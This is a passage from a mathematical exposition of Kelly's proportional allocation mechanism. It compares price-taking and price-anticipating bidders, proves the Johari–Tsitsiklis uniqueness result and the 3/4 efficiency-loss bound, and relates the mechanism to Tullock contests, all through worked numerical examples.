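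Dual feasibility can also be the only condition that fails. This happens when the bidder with utility 2x holds the whole resource at a price of 2, because the other bidder's marginal utility of 3 exceeds the price.

In his thesis, Johari states the network's side of Kelly's scheme as axioms. Every link has a price, a bidder's price is the sum of the link prices along its cheapest path, and a link with spare capacity has a price of zero. If nobody bids, every link is idle, so every price is zero and cannot be 10. The false equilibrium also requires finite marginal utility at zero, so it cannot arise in the running example, where both bidders would bid at any price.

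### Proportional fairness

An allocation x is proportionally fair if a move to any other feasible allocation y produces percentage changes that add up to zero or less:

(y_1 − x_1)/x_1 + … + (y_R − x_R)/x_R ≤ 0.

The lecture slides *TCP Congestion Control* give the per-unit-charge version, which multiplies each bidder's term by its payment w_r.

The criterion follows from the logarithm in the surrogate utility. The slope of w_r ln x_r is w_r/x_r, so a small step from x towards y changes the surrogate objective in proportion to

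w_1(y_1 − x_1)/x_1 + … + w_R(y_R − x_R)/x_R.

If this sum were positive for some feasible y, a small step towards y would improve the objective, so x would not be the maximum. Conversely, if the sum is never positive, x is a maximum. The graph of a logarithm lies below its tangent, so ln y_r ≤ ln x_r + (y_r − x_r)/x_r. Multiplying by w_r and summing over r shows that the surrogate objective at y exceeds its value at x by at most the weighted sum of percentage changes. The allocations that are proportionally fair per unit charge are therefore exactly the solutions of the surrogate problem.

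In the running example, moving from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.7, 0.3) reduces bidder 1's amount by 12.5% and increases bidder 2's by 50%. Weighted by 4 and 1, these changes sum to −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. The same is true of every reallocation of a single resource that uses the full capacity and gives no share to anyone who bid nothing. Since w_r/x_r equals the price p for everyone who bids, the weighted sum is p times the change in the total amount, which is zero.

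If an allocation is not proportionally fair, some move away from it has a positive sum. In the earlier network with one long route and two short ones, all paying the same, an even split is not proportionally fair. Moving to the surrogate solution cuts the long route's rate by a third and raises each short route's rate by a third, so the proportional changes add up to +1/3.

Other surrogate functions give other kinds of fairness. The slides on TCP list a family of utility functions with slope x^(−α), where α is a parameter. Setting α = 1 gives the logarithm and proportional fairness, and α = 2 gives what the slides call harmonic-mean fairness. As α grows without limit, the allocation approaches max-min fairness, which makes the smallest rate as large as possible. In the two-link network, the long route's rate is 1/3 at α = 1, about 0.41 at α = 2, and close to 1/2 for very large α. Proportional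 fairness gives a long route less than max-min fairness does because it takes into account that the route uses capacity other bidders could use on both links.

Kelly and colleagues characterise the system optimum by a proportional fairness criterion. The criterion applies to rates for given payments, so two bidders who pay the same for one resource get the same amount of it. A bidder who can afford to pay more gets more, and the criterion does not cover whether the payments themselves are fair.

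### The first welfare theorem and the assumption of price taking

In economics, the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics is the result that competitive equilibria are Pareto efficient. Johari presents the efficiency of Kelly's rule as a special case, and for one resource a short proof works without any derivatives. Let x be the amounts in a competitive equilibrium with price p, and let y be any other feasible allocation. Bidder r could have bought y_r by bidding py_r, and it chose not to, so

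U_r(y_r) − py_r ≤ U_r(x_r) − px_r.

Adding this up over all bidders gives

U(y) ≤ U(x) − p(C − S(y)) ≤ U(x),

where U is total utility and S(y) is the sum of the amounts in y. The last step holds because y uses at most C and p is positive.

This proof does not use concavity, so any competitive equilibrium is a social optimum even if utilities are not concave. Without concavity, however, an equilibrium may not exist. The earlier pair of bidders with utility x² has none, even though their even split satisfies the optimality conditions, because at any price a price taker with this utility always wants to buy more. At a price of 1, for example, each bidder pays 0.5 for a half worth 0.25 to it and believes that a bid of 3 would buy 3 units worth 9. Concavity guarantees existence through the earlier proof's step from an optimum to an equilibrium. That step corresponds to the second welfare theorem,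 by which, under suitable assumptions, markets can reach any Pareto efficient allocation as a competitive equilibrium.

Efficiency here still means the largest sum of utilities, assuming money is worth the same to everyone. Johari links a defence of that assumption to the economist Alfred Marshall's analysis of a single market in isolation. The assumption is reasonable if bidders spend only a small part of their income on the resource and other prices stay the same.

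Kelly's result also depends on the manager selling the whole capacity. Johari points out that a manager interested in revenue might advertise less than it has. In the running example this would gain nothing, because the bids total 5 at any capacity. But suppose two price takers each have utility −1/x, and so marginal utility 1/x². With capacity C, each receives C/2, the price is 4/C², and revenue is 4/C. Hiding half of a capacity of 1 would raise revenue from 4 to 8 and lower total utility from −4 to −8.

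The strongest assumption is that bidders take the price as given. In the running example, bidder 1 holds 80% of the resource but still treats the price of 5 as fixed. For each of three bids, the following table compares the payoff bidder 1 expects with the payoff it would get once the manager recalculated the price, if bidder 2 kept its bid at 1.

| Bid by bidder 1 | Amount expected at price 5 | Payoff expected | Actual price | Actual amount | Actual payoff |
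|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.600 | −5.04 | 4 | 0.750 | −4.15 |
| 4 | 0.800 | −4.89 | 5 | 0.800 | −4.89 |
| 5 | 1.000 | −5.00 | 6 | 0.833 | −5.73 |

A bid of 4 is best for bidder 1 if it takes the price as given. But if it cut its bid to 3, the price would fall to 4, and it would save 1 in payment while losing only 0.05 of the resource, raising its payoff by about 0.74. The bids (4, 1) are therefore a competitive equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium. The price-taking assumption is easier to defend when every bidder is small. Johari shows that, if marginal utilities have a common upper bound, the efficiency ratio under price anticipation approaches 1 as the number of bidders grows and each one's share shrinks to zero.

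## The Nash equilibrium when bidders foresee their effect on the price

In the running example, bidder 1 could raise its payoff by cutting its bid from 4 to 3, because the price fell along with the bid. A price anticipator takes this effect into account when it chooses a bid. Write W for the sum of all bids, so that the price is p = W/C. Bidder r's payoff is then

U_r(C w_r/W) − w_r if w_r > 0, and U_r(0) if w_r = 0.

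A bid of zero needs its own case because w_r/W has no value when nobody bids.

### The first-order condition

Suppose that the other bids are not all zero and that bidder r adds a little to its own. Its amount x_r = C w_r/W then grows at the rate

C/W − C w_r/W² = (1/p)(1 − x_r/C).

The term C/W, or 1/p, is what the extra money buys at the current price. The term subtracted from it is what the bidder loses because the price rises on everything it was already buying. Suppose bids of 4/3 and 2/3 for a capacity of 1 put the price at 2. If the higher bidder adds 0.01 and treats the price as fixed, it expects to gain 0.005 of the resource. But the price rises to 2.01, and the bidder gains only about 0.0017, a third as much, because it already holds two thirds of the resource.

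Multiplying by marginal utility and subtracting the cost of the extra money gives the slope of the payoff, U_r′(x_r)(1 − x_r/C)/p − 1. The payoff is concave in the bidder's own bid, so a bid is optimal exactly when

U_r′(x_r)(1 − x_r/C) = p if x_r > 0;

U_r′(0) ≤ p if x_r = 0.

These conditions differ from a price taker's only by the factor 1 − x_r/C, the fraction of the resource that goes to everyone else. Dividing by this factor gives a marginal utility of p/(1 − x_r/C), which is the bidder's true cost of one more unit. A bidder with 1% of the resource faces a marginal cost about 1% above the price, and a bidder with half of it faces twice the price. Large bidders therefore stop buying while their marginal utility is still well above the price. A bidder that receives nothing has no existing purchase to make more expensive, so it decides whether to enter just as a price taker would.

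Hajek (2002), in *Do Greedy Autonomous Systems Make for a Sensible Internet?*, calls the price taker's choice a "flash response" and the price anticipator's a "considered response". He points out that a price taker in the Kelly mechanism can tell from its own bid and the price whether to bid more or less, but a price anticipator also needs to know the capacity C. This qualifies Johari's defence of Nash equilibrium, that a bidder can check its bid from that bid and the price alone.

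### Why a lone bidder has no best bid

The first-order condition requires at least one other positive bid. If only one bidder wants the resource, any positive bid wins all of it. With utility 3x and capacity 1, a bid of 1 gives a payoff of 2, and a bid of 0.01 gives 2.99. Lowering the bid raises the payoff as long as the bid stays positive, but the payoff drops to 0 at a bid of zero, which wins nothing. No bid is therefore best, so no Nash equilibrium exists. If the lone bidder instead takes the price as given, there is an equilibrium in which it bids 3 and the price is 3.

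One remedy is for the manager to act as though it had placed a small bid itself. Johari and Tsitsiklis describe a model by Maheswaran and Başar in which bidder r receives w_r/(W + ε) of the resource for some fixed ε > 0. With ε = 0.03, the lone bidder with utility 3x does best by bidding 0.27 and receives 90% of the resource.

By the same argument, when there are two or more bidders, every equilibrium has at least two positive bids. If nobody bids, any bidder can get the whole resource for almost nothing. If only one bidder bids, it can lower its bid without losing any of the resource.

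### The modified welfare problem

The price taker's conditions matched those of the welfare problem, with the price in place of the multiplier. The price anticipator's conditions match those of another welfare problem, in which each utility U_r gives way to a modified utility Û_r with slope

Û_r′(x) = U_r′(x)(1 − x/C).

Johari and Tsitsiklis credit this observation to Hajek and Gopalakrishnan, and they prove the following version. Suppose that there are at least two bidders and that every utility is concave, strictly increasing and continuously differentiable. Then exactly one Nash equilibrium exists, and its allocation is the unique solution of the problem

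maximise Û_1(x_1) + … + Û_R(x_R)

subject to x_1 + … + x_R ≤ C, and every x_r ≥ 0.

The modified utility itself is

Û_r(x) = (1 − x/C) U_r(x) + (1/C) × (the integral of U_r from 0 to x).

Differentiating the first term gives −U_r(x)/C + (1 − x/C)U_r′(x), and differentiating the second gives U_r(x)/C. These sum to (1 − x/C)U_r′(x), the required slope. Johari and Tsitsiklis also interpret Û_r(x) as the bidder's expected utility if it receives x with probability 1 − x/C and otherwise receives an amount drawn uniformly at random between 0 and x.

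The first of the proof's three steps is to show that any equilibrium has at least two positive bids. The other bidders' total is then positive for every bidder, so each bidder's payoff is strictly concave in its own bid. The first-order conditions are therefore necessary and sufficient for an equilibrium.

The second step is to show that the modified problem has one solution and one multiplier. Since U_r′ never increases and 1 − x/C strictly decreases, Û_r′ strictly decreases, so Û_r is strictly concave even when U_r is linear. For example, two bidders who both have utility 3x have many competitive equilibria as price takers, but only one Nash equilibrium as price anticipators, in which each bids 3/4.

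The last step recovers the bids from the solution of the modified problem. Let ρ be the multiplier on its capacity constraint, and let each bidder offer w_r = ρx_r. The bids add up to ρC, so the manager sets the price at ρ and gives each bidder x_r. The optimality conditions of the modified problem then become the first-order conditions of the game, provided at least two bidders receive positive amounts. At least two must, because if one bidder received everything, the slope of its modified utility would be zero and so would ρ. Every other bidder's marginal utility at zero would then exceed ρ, violating dual feasibility.

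The Nash equilibrium price is therefore a Lagrange multiplier too, but of the modified problem. As in any Kelly mechanism, it is also the multiplier of the surrogate problem with utilities w_r ln x_r, which takes the bids w_r as given. The modified problem can be used to predict those bids, and hence the price.

According to Johari and Tsitsiklis, Gibbens and Kelly had earlier proved that a unique equilibrium exists in the special case of linear utilities, and La and Anantharam had proved the same for bids restricted to a range between two positive limits.

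### The running example

With utilities 4 ln x and ln x and a capacity of 1, the first-order conditions are

4(1 − x_1)/x_1 = p and (1 − x_2)/x_2 = p, with x_1 + x_2 = 1.

Replacing 1 − x_1 by x_2 and 1 − x_2 by x_1 gives 4x_2/x_1 = x_1/x_2. Therefore x_1 = 2x_2, so the amounts are 2/3 and 1/3, and the price is 2. The bids are 4/3 and 2/3.

| | Price takers | Price anticipators |
|---|---|---|
| Bids | 4 and 1 | 4/3 and 2/3 |
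| Price | 5 | 2 |
| Amounts | 0.8 and 0.2 | 2/3 and 1/3 |
| Marginal utilities | 5 and 5 | 6 and 3 |
| Payoffs | −4.89 and −2.61 | −2.96 and −1.77 |
| Total utility | −2.50 | −2.72 |

Bidder 1 cuts its bid by two thirds and bidder 2 by only one third, so the resource is divided too evenly. Moving 0.01 of it from bidder 2 to bidder 1 would add about 0.06 to bidder 1's utility and take about 0.03 from bidder 2's. Both bidders still prefer this outcome to the competitive equilibrium, because together they pay 2 instead of 5.

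Hajek and Gopalakrishnan's theorem does not strictly cover this example, because logarithmic utilities have no finite slope at zero. *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games* proves that the equilibrium is unique for logarithmic utilities, even when bidders have minimum bids and budgets.

The same paper gives a practical setting for these utilities. Several tenants, such as virtual mobile operators, buy bandwidth from the owner of a wireless network and divide it among their own users. A tenant with N users that aims for proportional fairness among them has utility N ln x, plus terms that the bids do not affect. The running example could describe one tenant with four users and another with one. At the social optimum, each tenant has 0.2 of the bandwidth per user. At the Nash equilibrium, the large tenant has about 0.17 per user and the small one about 0.33, so the users of the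 tenant with more power over the price do worse.

In the example, where C = 1, the modified utilities are 4(ln x − x) and ln x − x, and the multiplier is 2. This is the rate at which the maximum of their sum would rise if the limit on x_1 + x_2 increased and the two functions stayed the same. A real expansion would also change the functions, since the factor 1 − x/C depends on C. With capacity C, the equilibrium amounts are 2C/3 and C/3, so total true utility rises at the rate 5/C. At C = 1, extra capacity is worth 5 per unit to the bidders, but its price is 2. If expansion cost 3 per unit, a manager who relied on the price would wrongly reject it.

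### Why the modified objective is not a potential function

Some games have a potential function, which depends on everyone's actions and rises whenever one player changes its action to its own benefit. If players take turns making such changes, the potential climbs until nobody can gain. Johari and Tsitsiklis point out that the sum of the modified utilities is not a potential for the Kelly mechanism, even though the equilibrium allocation maximises it.

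Johari explains why in his thesis. The modified objective depends on the amounts, but bidders choose bids. When bidder r raises its bid, its own amount grows and every other bidder's shrinks, so the objective rises only if bidder r's modified slope is above the bid-weighted average of all the modified slopes. Bidder r's payoff, however, rises if its modified slope is above the price. The average equals the price at equilibrium but generally not elsewhere.

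Suppose both bidders in the running example bid 0.4. The price is 0.8, each receives half of the resource, and the modified slopes are 4 for bidder 1 and 1 for bidder 2. Bidder 2 gains by raising its bid slightly, because its modified slope exceeds the price. But this moves some of the resource away from bidder 1, whose modified slope is higher, so the modified objective falls.

Doubling every bid leaves the allocated amounts and the modified objective unchanged, but it doubles the price and can make a profitable increase in a bid unprofitable. The modified problem thus identifies the equilibrium without showing that bidders who keep improving their own payoffs will reach it. Showing that requires separate arguments about how bids adjust.

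### The price is always lower than the multiplier of the welfare problem

Johari shows that the Nash equilibrium price ρ is strictly below μ, the multiplier at the social optimum, whenever at least two bidders compete. Suppose ρ were at least μ. Every bidder with a positive amount at the Nash equilibrium would have marginal utility ρ/(1 − x_r/C) there, which is more than μ. Since no marginal utility exceeds μ at the social optimum, each of these bidders would receive more at the optimum than at the equilibrium. But their equilibrium amounts already add up to C, so their total at the optimum would exceed C, which is impossible.

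Every bidder that receives a positive amount at the social optimum also receives something at the Nash equilibrium, because its marginal utility at zero is at least μ, which is more than ρ. The converse can fail. With utilities 3x and 2x, the second bidder gets nothing at the social optimum and two fifths of the resource at equilibrium.

The manager always earns less from price anticipators than from price takers, because its revenue is the price times C and the price is lower. The shortfall can be small or nearly total. In Hajek's example, a bank hands out C dollars to n players in proportion to the money they put in. Each player's utility is the money it receives, so price takers would put in C dollars altogether and gain nothing. Price anticipators each put in C(n − 1)/n² dollars. With 10 dollars and three players, each puts in about 2.22 dollars and gets back 3.33, so the bank recovers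 about 6.67. As the number of players grows, the bank recovers nearly everything.

Johari's opposite case has two bidders with utilities x and εx, where ε is small. The competitive price is 1, but the Nash equilibrium price is ε/(1 + ε), so the mechanism loses almost all of its revenue. For linear utilities, he also proves that the price is at least half of the second-highest slope. At a lower price, the two bidders with the highest slopes would each need more than half of the resource to satisfy their first-order conditions. A Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, would charge the second-highest slope per unit, so the Kelly mechanism collects at least half as much.

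Johari notes that some bidders can have lower payoffs at the Nash equilibrium than at the competitive equilibrium, even when the price is lower. Suppose that bidder 1 values the resource at 5 per unit up to 0.9 and at almost nothing beyond that, and that many tiny bidders value every unit at 1. At the competitive equilibrium the price is 1, and bidder 1 buys 0.9 for a payoff of 3.6. At the Nash equilibrium the price is still very close to 1, because none of the tiny bidders has a noticeable effect on it. Bidder 1 buys the amount x at which 5(1 − x) = 1, which is 0.8, and its payoff is 3.2. The tiny bidders now bid 0.2 in total instead of 0.1, so obtaining 0.9 would cost bidder 1 about 1.8.

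### When the equilibrium is also a social optimum

The Nash equilibrium allocation can still be a social optimum. The exact condition follows from comparing the two sets of first-order conditions. Suppose that one allocation x satisfies both, and that n bidders receive a positive amount. Each of these bidders has

U_r′(x_r) = μ and U_r′(x_r)(1 − x_r/C) = p.

Dividing the equations gives 1 − x_r/C = p/μ for each of the n bidders that receive a positive amount. The right side is the same for all of them, so each receives C/n and the price is p = (1 − 1/n)μ. Since the price is positive, n is at least 2. A bidder that receives nothing must satisfy U_r′(0) ≤ p at equilibrium, which is stricter than the condition U_r′(0) ≤ μ at the social optimum.

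The argument also works in reverse. Suppose that at some social optimum n ≥ 2 bidders each receive C/n and every excluded bidder has U_r′(0) ≤ (1 − 1/n)μ. Then this allocation and the price (1 − 1/n)μ satisfy the equilibrium conditions, and because the equilibrium is unique, it must be this one. The Nash equilibrium is therefore socially optimal exactly when

1. some social optimum divides the resource equally among the n bidders that receive anything, with n at least 2; and
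2. every bidder excluded from it has U_r′(0) ≤ (1 − 1/n)μ.

Three bidders with linear utilities of slopes 1, 1 and 0.4, sharing a capacity of 1, illustrate the second requirement. Any division of the whole resource between the first two bidders is socially optimal, including the equal one, and μ = 1. The threshold for the third bidder is (1 − 1/2) × 1 = 0.5, which is above its slope of 0.4, so it stays out. The first two bidders bid 1/4 each and receive half of the resource each, the price is 1/2, and no utility is lost.

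If the third slope is 0.6, the social optimum is the same, but the third bidder now enters because 0.6 is above the threshold of 0.5. The first-order conditions 1 − x_1 = 1 − x_2 = 0.6(1 − x_3) = p and the capacity constraint give p = 6/11 and amounts of 5/11, 5/11 and 1/11. Total utility is about 0.964, compared with 1 at the optimum. The first two bidders hold back, which pushes the price below the 0.6 that the third is willing to pay, so the third receives a share that it would not get at the optimum.

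Identical bidders with strictly concave utilities always meet the condition, since they all receive the same positive share at the social optimum. Different bidders can also meet it, but only by coincidence. With utilities ln x and 2x and a capacity of 1, both marginal utilities equal 2 at the even split, so the even split is both the social optimum and the Nash equilibrium, with a price of 1. If the capacity is 2, the social optimum gives the first bidder 0.5 and the second 1.5, but the first bidder receives about 0.78 at the Nash equilibrium. The running example fails the first requirement because its social optimum is (0.8, 0.2).

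Even when the allocations coincide, the Nash equilibrium price is lower than the multiplier μ. With n active bidders it is (1 − 1/n)μ, which is half of μ for two bidders and 90% of μ for ten. When the allocations differ, total utility can be lost.

### Linear utilities and Tullock contests

Suppose that every bidder has a linear utility a_r x and that the capacity is 1. Bidder r's payoff is then

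a_r × w_r/W − w_r.

Economists call this game a lottery contest or Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980 to study rent seeking, such as lobbying for a government favour. Contestants spend money or effort to win a prize worth a_r to contestant r, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. Bitcoin mining works the same way, since a miner's chance of adding the next block and collecting the reward is proportional to its computing power.

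In the contest a player has a chance w_r/W of winning the whole prize, while in the Kelly mechanism it receives the fraction w_r/W for certain. The two are worth the same on average only if utility is linear. With a strictly concave utility, half of the resource is worth more than half as much as the whole, so the certain share is worth more.

The first-order condition for a linear utility, a_r(1 − x_r) = p, gives x_r = 1 − p/a_r, or zero if a_r is at most p. The price is the number at which these amounts add up to 1. Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation*, state this solution for any number of players with unequal valuations and costs. If the k bidders with the highest slopes are active, then

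p = (k − 1)/(1/a_1 + … + 1/a_k).

To find k, one starts with the two highest slopes and adds bidders in descending order for as long as the next slope is above the current price. With slopes of 3 and 2, the price is 6/5. A third bidder with slope 1 would stay out, but one with slope 1.5 would enter, raising the price to 4/3 and receiving one ninth of the resource.

For three bidders, Díaz-García and colleagues state the entry test using each bidder's cost per unit of value, which here is 1/a_r. The weakest bidder stays out if its cost per unit of value is at least the sum of the other two's. With slopes 1, 1 and 0.4, the third bidder stays out because its cost per unit of value is 2.5 and the other two sum to 2. If its slope is 0.6 instead, its cost per unit of value is about 1.67, so it enters, as the coincidence condition implies. With only two bidders, both always enter.

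Such a formula is unusual among contests. In the wider family that includes Tullock's model, a contestant's chance of winning depends on its spending raised to some power. Ewerhart (2026) shows in *Solving the n-player Tullock contest* that no formula using only basic arithmetic and roots gives the equilibrium in general. Known exceptions include contests with equal valuations, two players, or constant returns, where the power is 1, as in the Kelly mechanism.

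The lottery contest has a weaker kind of potential, although the modified objective is not a potential function. Ewerhart (2017), in *The lottery contest is a best-response potential game*, proves that there is a single function of all the bids such that, with the others' bids held fixed, each bidder's best reply is the bid that maximizes it. When every bidder has the same slope a, one such function is a times the sum of w_r w_s over all pairs of bidders, minus W³/3. Its slope in w_r is W² times the slope of bidder r's payoff, so the function and the payoff rise and fall together as w_r changes.

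The uniqueness theorem covers only definite bids, not bidders who randomise or coordinate. Two bidders with utility x each bid 1/4 at equilibrium and have a payoff of 1/4. They have a reason to collude, because each would have a payoff of nearly 1/2 if both bid almost nothing. Suppose a mediator draws a pair of bids at random and recommends one to each bidder. The scheme is a coarse correlated equilibrium if neither bidder would do better, on average, by ignoring the mediator and always making some fixed bid.

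*Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) proves that the only such plan in this contest is for both to bid 1/4 every time. Let each bidder in turn switch to 1/4 while the other keeps its recommended bid w_1 or w_2, and add up the two gains. The total is

[w_1 + 1/(1 + 4w_1) − 3/4] + [w_2 + 1/(1 + 4w_2) − 3/4].

Each bracket is zero when the bid is 1/4 and positive otherwise. Under any plan that doesn't always have both bidders bid 1/4, the total gain is therefore positive on average, so at least one bidder would prefer to ignore the mediator. The paper extends the result to any number of players with linear costs. The lottery contest also has no equilibrium in random bids, since every such equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

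## How much total utility is lost

A price anticipator with a large share bids less than a price taker would at the same price, so the Nash equilibrium usually divides the resource too evenly and total utility falls short of the social optimum. Johari and Tsitsiklis's main theorem is that the shortfall is at most a quarter of the optimal total, provided that utilities are concave and no bidder has negative utility from receiving nothing.

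### Two bidders with linear utilities

Suppose two bidders have utilities a_1 x and a_2 x, with a_1 > a_2, and share a capacity of 1. Johari works this case out in full. Bidder 1 receives a_1/(a_1 + a_2), bidder 2 receives the rest, and the price is a_1 a_2/(a_1 + a_2). The social optimum gives everything to bidder 1, for a total utility of a_1, so the efficiency ratio is

(a_1² + a_2²)/(a_1² + a_1 a_2).

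With slopes of 1 and 1/2, the players receive 2/3 and 1/3, and the price is 1/3. Total utility is 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6, against a maximum of 1, so the ratio is 5/6.

The ratio is close to 1 if the slopes are nearly equal, because it then hardly matters who gets the resource. It is also close to 1 if bidder 2's slope is tiny, because bidder 2 then gets almost nothing. The worst case lies in between, at a_2 = (√2 − 1)a_1, or about 0.414 a_1, where the ratio is 2√2 − 2, or about 0.828. Two bidders with linear utilities therefore lose at most about 17% of the maximum total utility.

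### Why at least half of the utility remains

For any number of bidders and any concave utilities, a short argument shows that the loss is at most half. The equilibrium allocation maximises the sum of the modified utilities Û_r, so it can only be a bad allocation if the modified utilities differ a lot from the true ones. Johari and Tsitsiklis show that they do not: for any amount x up to C,

U_r(x)/2 ≤ Û_r(x) ≤ U_r(x).

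The upper limit holds because Û_r(x) is an average of the bidder's utility over amounts no larger than x, and utility rises with the amount. For the lower limit, concavity and U_r(0) ≥ 0 imply that an amount z below x is worth at least the fraction z/x of U_r(x). The average utility over amounts from 0 to x is then at least U_r(x)/2. Û_r(x) is a weighted average of this average utility and U_r(x), so it is also at least U_r(x)/2.

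Let x now be the equilibrium allocation and y a social optimum, and write U and Û for the totals over all bidders. Then

U(y)/2 ≤ Û(y) ≤ Û(x) ≤ U(x).

The middle step holds because x maximises Û. With slopes of 1 and 1/2, the four numbers are 0.5, 0.5, 0.583 and 0.833, so most of the gap between the first and last numbers comes from the last step.

No market loses a full half, because the steps cannot all be tight at once. The last step is tight only if every bidder's equilibrium share is negligible. But if the bidder with the highest marginal utility holds almost nothing, the price almost equals that marginal utility, so every other buyer's marginal utility is nearly as high and the loss is tiny.

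### Why linear utilities are the worst case

To find the exact limit, Johari and Tsitsiklis first show that replacing every utility by a straight line can only lower the efficiency ratio. Let g_r be bidder r's marginal utility at its equilibrium amount x_r, and let g be the largest of these numbers. The graph of a concave function lies below its tangent, so

U_r(y_r) ≤ U_r(x_r) + g_r(y_r − x_r).

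Each tangent has the height U_r(x_r) − g_r x_r at zero. Let A be the sum of these heights, and let B be the sum of the g_r x_r. Total utility at equilibrium is exactly A + B. Since the amounts in y add up to C, total utility at the optimum is at most A + gC. Therefore

U(x)/U(y) ≥ (A + B)/(A + gC) ≥ B/(gC).

The last step needs A to be nonnegative. This holds because each tangent line's value at zero is at least U_r(0), which is at least zero. Since B is at most gC, subtracting A from the numerator and denominator lowers the fraction or leaves it unchanged.

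The fraction B/(gC) is the efficiency ratio of the game in which each bidder r has the linear utility g_r x. That game has the same equilibrium as the original, because the first-order conditions depend only on marginal utilities at the equilibrium amounts. So for every game with concave utilities, there is a game with linear utilities that has the same equilibrium bids and amounts and an equal or lower efficiency ratio.

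Replacing the bidders' utilities with linear ones can make the ratio of equilibrium utility to optimal utility much lower. The earlier bidders, with utilities 4√x and 2√x and a capacity of 1, receive about 0.614 and 0.386 at the Nash equilibrium. Their total utility is 4.376 and the optimum is 4.472, so the ratio is about 0.979. Their marginal utilities at the equilibrium are about 2.55 and 1.61. Two bidders with linear utilities of those slopes would receive the same amounts, but their ratio would be 0.857.

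Johari and Tsitsiklis, in *A Game Theoretic View of Efficiency Loss in Resource Allocation*, describe this reduction as the key to the method. It replaces a search over all concave functions with one ordinary minimisation problem for each number of bidders, in which the only unknowns are slopes and amounts.

### The minimisation that gives three quarters

Choose units so that the capacity is 1 and the highest slope is 1, which makes the optimal total utility 1 as well. Suppose the bidder with slope 1 holds the share s at equilibrium. Its first-order condition sets the price at 1 − s. Any other bidder with a positive amount x_r has slope a_r with a_r(1 − x_r) = 1 − s, so a_r = (1 − s)/(1 − x_r). Bidders that receive nothing affect neither total, so we can ignore them. Total utility at equilibrium is then

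s + the sum over the other bidders of (1 − s) x_r/(1 − x_r).

The other bidders hold 1 − s between them. Because x/(1 − x) is a convex function, the sum is smallest when they hold equal shares, and it falls further as their number grows and each share shrinks. In the limit every x_r/(1 − x_r) is just x_r, and total utility is

s + (1 − s)².

This is smallest at s = 1/2, where it equals 3/4.

The loss in this limit is 1 minus that expression, or s(1 − s). The equilibrium gives 1 − s of the resource to small bidders, who value each unit at 1 − s instead of 1, so each unit they receive reduces total utility by s. The loss is small when s is near 0, because the small bidders get most of the resource but value it almost as much as the highest-value bidder does. It is also small when s is near 1, because they get little of the resource.

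The following table shows one bidder of slope 1 competing against n bidders of slope 1/2. The multiplier at the social optimum is 1 in every row.

| Number of bidders with slope 1/2 | Price | Share of the bidder with slope 1 | Efficiency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| 10 | 0.476 | 0.524 | 0.762 |
| 100 | 0.498 | 0.502 | 0.751 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The theorem's constant of 3/4 cannot be any higher, because markets of this kind come as close to it as we like, though no finite market reaches it. More competition lowers total utility in these markets, because each new small bidder pushes the price up towards 1/2 and the large bidder cuts its share. The same limit of 3/4 holds in networks where bidders bid separately for each link.

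### A bound from the largest share

Johari and Tsitsiklis's 3/4 is a single bound for all markets. Caragiannis and colleagues' proof for their wider family of mechanisms contains a finer result for the Kelly mechanism, which is the member of that family with parameter α = 1.

Let s be the share of the bidder with the highest marginal utility g at equilibrium, so that p = g(1 − s). Every other bidder with a positive amount has marginal utility of at least p. With a capacity of 1,

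B ≥ gs + p(1 − s) = g[s + (1 − s)²].

Dividing by g and using the inequality U(x)/U(y) ≥ B/g from the tangent argument gives

efficiency ratio ≥ 1 − s + s².

An active bidder's marginal utility is p divided by one minus its share, so the bidder with the highest marginal utility also has the largest share. The manager can therefore find s by dividing the largest bid by the sum of the bids, without knowing any utility function.

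| Largest share s | Efficiency ratio is at least | Loss is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9525 | 4.75% |
| 10% | 0.91 | 9% |
| 25% | 0.8125 | 18.75% |
| 50% | 0.75 | 25% |

Above 50% the guarantee improves again, returning to 0.91 at 90%. No guarantee based on s alone can be better, because a game with one bidder of slope 1 and very many bidders of slope just above 1 − s comes arbitrarily close to this one.

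Knowing all the bids gives a better bound than knowing only the largest share, s. Keeping each bidder's exact marginal utility in the sum, instead of replacing it by p, shows that the ratio is at least (1 − s) times the sum of s_r/(1 − s_r), where s_r is bidder r's share. When two bidders hold half each, this bound is 1, so no utility is lost, while the largest share alone guarantees only 0.75. When they hold 3/5 and 2/5, the bound is 0.867, compared with 0.76 from the largest share alone.

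Without the condition U_r(0) ≥ 0, the ratio can fall below 3/4. In the example with slopes 1 and 1/2, subtracting 1/2 from the utility of the bidder with slope 1 lowers total utility to 1/3 at equilibrium and 1/2 at the optimum, so the ratio is 2/3.

Bounding the loss in money avoids this problem. By the tangent inequality, U(y) − U(x) is at most gC − B, which by the share argument is at most gCs(1 − s). Since g(1 − s) = p, the loss is at most psC, the largest bid. This holds whatever the signs of the utilities, so the bound also covers the running example, where the Nash equilibrium loses about 0.22 in total utility and the largest bid is 4/3. In the limiting market with ratio 3/4, the loss and the largest bid are both 1/4.

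### When a large market is nearly efficient

A large market is nearly efficient if every bidder holds only a small share of the resource. If no bidder holds more than 1%, the loss is below 1% of the optimal total utility, for any number of bidders and any concave utilities. Having many bidders does not guarantee a small loss, since a market with one bidder of slope 1 and a hundred of slope 1/2 loses about 25%.

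Johari's limit theorem instead assumes that each bidder's share shrinks to zero as others join and that marginal utilities have a common upper bound. He proves that the price then rises to γ, the highest marginal utility that the bidders reach or approach. Buyers' marginal utilities lie between the price and γ, so the efficiency ratio is at least the price divided by γ, which tends to 1. The Nash equilibrium price and the multiplier of the welfare problem also converge to each other.

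The common limit on marginal utilities is necessary. Suppose the r-th bidder to join has utility 2^r x, so each newcomer values the resource twice as highly as the one before. However large the market, only the two newest bidders buy. Their slopes are in the ratio 2 to 1, so the price is a third of the highest slope, and the third-highest slope is only a quarter of the highest. Each bidder gets nothing once two more have joined, so each one's amount tends to zero. But the ratio of equilibrium to maximum total utility stays at 5/6, because the largest share is always 2/3.

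### A proof with rectangles, and the link to traffic

Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos had found a matching bound in a model of road traffic where each driver takes the fastest route and the delay on a road is a linear function of its traffic, plus a constant. The drivers' total travel time is at most 4/3 (the inverse of 3/4) times the minimum. Johari and Tsitsiklis noticed the match but doubted that the two games were related, because the traffic result fails badly for general delay functions, while theirs holds for all concave utilities.

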